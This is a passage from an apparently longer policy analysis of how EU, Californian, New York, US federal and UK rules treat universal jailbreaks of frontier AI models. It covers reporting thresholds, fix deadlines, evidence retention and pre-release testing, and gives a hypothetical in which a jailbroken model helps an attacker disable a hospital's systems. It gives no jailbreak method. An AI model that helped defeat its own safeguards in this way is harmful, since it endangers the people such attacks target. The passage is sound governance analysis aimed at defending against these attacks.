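The bill that New York legislators first passed came closer to covering the test case. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), it also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal jailbreak in a highly capable model could well have qualified. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition instead, so it has the same gap.

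Legislators did get a faster deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and would have required developers to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Under the final version, developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation, but it doesn't add a requirement to report dangers that haven't yet caused harm.

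The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad rulemaking power that California's agency lacks. The department could use it to ask for more detail in reports, but it would risk a lawsuit if it added harmless jailbreaks to a definition that legislators deliberately narrowed. Both states' laws may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

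### If the harm comes later

A hypothetical timeline shows how much these definitions matter. A developer confirms a universal jailbreak on 1 March. An attacker uses it on 2 March to obtain a working exploit, and the developer patches the jailbreak on 4 March. On 10 April, the attacker uses the exploit to shut down a hospital's computers, causing $30 million of damage. Investigators connect the attack to the model on 20 April.

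If the developer had signed the EU code and the attack fell under EU rules, the developer would have to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 April, or by 22 April if the disruption was serious and irreversible. The developer would not have to report the attack to California or New York unless it had also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, because $30 million in damage is far below their threshold. If the damage had exceeded $1 billion and the model had carried out the attack unsupervised, the deadlines would be 23 April in New York and 5 May in California.

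By then the evidence might be gone. Under a 30-day rule like Anthropic's, the developer would have deleted the attacker's conversation around 1 April unless a safety investigation had given it a reason to keep the record. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, says in a recital that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident, and that developers need ways to keep track of it beforehand.

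Legislators could deal with this more directly by requiring developers to keep suspicious traffic for a year once they confirm a universal jailbreak. Such a rule would be much less disruptive than withdrawing the model, though it would reduce privacy for honest customers whose conversations looked suspicious.

### The US federal government and the UK

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is only indirectly relevant to jailbreaks. It creates a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate how they find vulnerabilities in software, such as browsers and operating systems, and distribute patches. If someone used a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a browser, the clearinghouse could help the browser's maker repair it, but the order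 doesn't give the clearinghouse the job of repairing the model's safeguards.

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no duties for jailbreaks found after release, so officials can't use it to make a developer fix or withdraw a model.

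Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. If the jailbreak in the test case were in one of Anthropic's models, officials would probably hear about it, but because of that promise, not the order.

Export controls come from separate legal powers, so the order's limits didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using them against Fable 5 ten days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company may need to keep foreign employees and contractors from using a controlled model even indirectly, for example through an internal tool that automatically sends it requests.

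But export controls are poorly suited to jailbreaks, because they restrict people by nationality. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could might comply with a similar order by blocking only foreigners. That would cut off a foreign hospital's security team without stopping an American criminal from using the jailbreak.

Britain relies on developers' cooperation. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised the British AI Security Institute for recruiting leading researchers, but noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute can test a model and tell the developer what it finds, but it can't order a fix. It also couldn't have delayed GPT-5.6, in which it still expected to find universal jailbreaks.

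Voluntary testing has probably uncovered more universal jailbreaks than any legal reporting duty. Developers might share less with an institute that could fine them, and a small team of specialists can work faster without formal procedures. But under a voluntary system a developer can refuse access, and those most likely to refuse may have the worst safeguards.

### A standing process for reported jailbreaks

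CNAS wants the US government to prepare for the next jailbreak. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The two agencies would also reproduce and grade reported jailbreaks, share their findings within the government, and decide when it was safe to publish them.

The government would match its response to the severity of the problem, and could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In the test case, it could prepare hospitals or power companies for attacks while the developer was still working on a patch.

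The proposal would have been a clear improvement on the improvised process in June, but it doesn't require anyone to report a jailbreak, so the agencies would depend on companies and researchers to do so voluntarily. It also lists possible responses without saying how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each one. A standing process would have given officials better evidence about Fable 5, but without an agreed threshold, it wouldn't have settled the dispute over how much danger justified a shutdown.

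Giving these agencies control over publication is also risky. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it might find a working jailbreak useful and not want it fixed or published. Researchers might also resent replacing a company's confidentiality agreement with a government's. A default publication date that officials could postpone only for stated reasons would reduce both problems. CAISI could decide whether to postpone publication without the NSA, though it would still need the agency's expertise to judge some hacking jailbreaks.

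### A power to block or withdraw unsafe models

US legislators could give an agency a power designed for dangerous models, so officials wouldn't have to adapt export rules. Anthropic wants rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all leading developers. It has an interest in equal rules because it was the only company to lose its models in June. A rule based on resistance to jailbreaks might also favour Anthropic and OpenAI over Google and SpaceXAI, whose models did much worse in FAR.AI's tests. But a law with published criteria would be fairer to all four than an order sent by letter.

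The wording of the standard matters most. The British institute has reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a law that required models to have none would stop every release, as Anthropic has warned. If the law covered only new models, it could even make the public less safe, because people would keep using older models, some with much weaker safeguards, while better-protected replacements could never be approved.

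Legislators could instead set a minimum level of resistance, but a test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose a model passes if expert testers find no universal jailbreak in 20 hours, and that testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate.

| | Average time to find a jailbreak | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 hours | 14% | 35% |
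| Strong model | 40 hours | 61% | 94% |

The test separates the two models fairly well, but allowing only one attempt would block the strong one 39% of the time. Letting developers try again would block the strong model much less often, but it would let the weak one through about a third of the time. A longer test would be more accurate, but it would delay every release and occupy testers who are in short supply. Regulators could require a developer to change its safeguards before each new attempt, so that it couldn't pass by luck alone.

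Officials also need a way to act on a jailbreak discovered after release. Requiring a government to prove its case first may delay action too long, but without that requirement it may act on a rumour or a political grudge. As one compromise, an agency could suspend a model for a few days but would need evidence to extend the suspension. The developer could contest the extension in court. A mistaken shutdown would still be possible, but it would be much shorter than Fable 5's.

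None of these powers would work well on open-weight models, because a regulator couldn't recover the copies that people had already downloaded. The argument for checking models before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Deadlines for fixes

Developers currently decide for themselves how quickly to fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think their proposed clearinghouse could provide "an institutional basis for mandatory fix timelines". A deadline would help most with companies that ignore reports or leave them unaddressed for months. It would also give researchers some assurance that reporting a jailbreak privately will achieve something.

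Legislators would first have to decide what counts as a fix, since attackers can rewrite a blocked prompt. Blocking only the reported prompt would not make the model much safer, but no developer could block every variant.

The right deadline also depends on how hard the jailbreak is to fix. A ten-day limit would be reasonable if retraining a classifier is enough, but probably impossible to meet if the developer has to fix a fundamental weakness. A three-month limit would allow time for either repair, but some companies might then take the full three months to make a fix that needs only a few days.

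A strict deadline could also lead to worse patches. The quickest way to block a jailbreak is often to widen the safety margin, and a developer facing a fine would have little reason to worry about how many honest users were blocked as a result. Regulators could discourage this by requiring developers to report false positives along with the results of the patch.

Most of these problems are smaller if the deadline is for containing the jailbreak rather than permanently fixing it. In the test case, the developer might have three days to reduce the risk by any effective means, such as a new classifier, stricter account rules or a weaker model for the affected subject. It could then take longer to develop a permanent fix, as long as it regularly showed the regulator how often the jailbreak and its variants still worked. The rule would need an exception for open-weight models, or it would amount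 to a ban on releasing the most capable ones.

When the clock starts also matters. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". But the developer decides when it has confirmed the severity, so a company that wanted more time could keep investigating. Legislators could follow New York and start the clock when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief.

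### Would a duty to report discourage looking?

A company can't report a jailbreak it hasn't found, so a reporting duty may penalise the developers that search hardest. OpenAI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 through a huge automated search. A competitor that never searched might have as many jailbreaks in its model but none to report. If regulators published how many jailbreaks each company reported, the more careful company would look more dangerous.

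Fear of lawsuits adds to the problem, because a mandatory report could help someone prove negligence. The June order gave companies another reason for caution. If a report can lead to a shutdown, staff may prefer not to investigate an ambiguous result.

Some existing rules reduce these fears. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests and publish only anonymous totals. Legislators could also bar regulators from fining a developer for a jailbreak it reported promptly and contained in time. Companies that hid a jailbreak or did nothing about it would still face penalties.

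Legislators can also make it harder for developers to avoid learning about jailbreaks. Developers that sign the EU code agree to look for signs of serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to tell outsiders how to report them. Legislators could impose a similar duty for jailbreaks, along with a minimum amount of expert testing after release. A company could still search half-heartedly, but it couldn't excuse missing a method widely shared on social media by saying that nobody had reported it.

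A reporting duty would also have to exclude minor jailbreaks. Researchers often find prompts that reach only the safety margin, and an agency that received all of them might overlook a dangerous one. California's law has a clause on deceptive models that could help, because it applies when an event shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if no harm has occurred. Legislators could extend that clause to cases where a user defeats a released model's safeguards. It would then probably cover the universal jailbreak in the test case but not the one that Amazon found in Fable 5. Companies would still argue about what "materially" means, and developers would make the first assessment themselves, so the agency would need the power to ask for the evidence behind a decision not to report.
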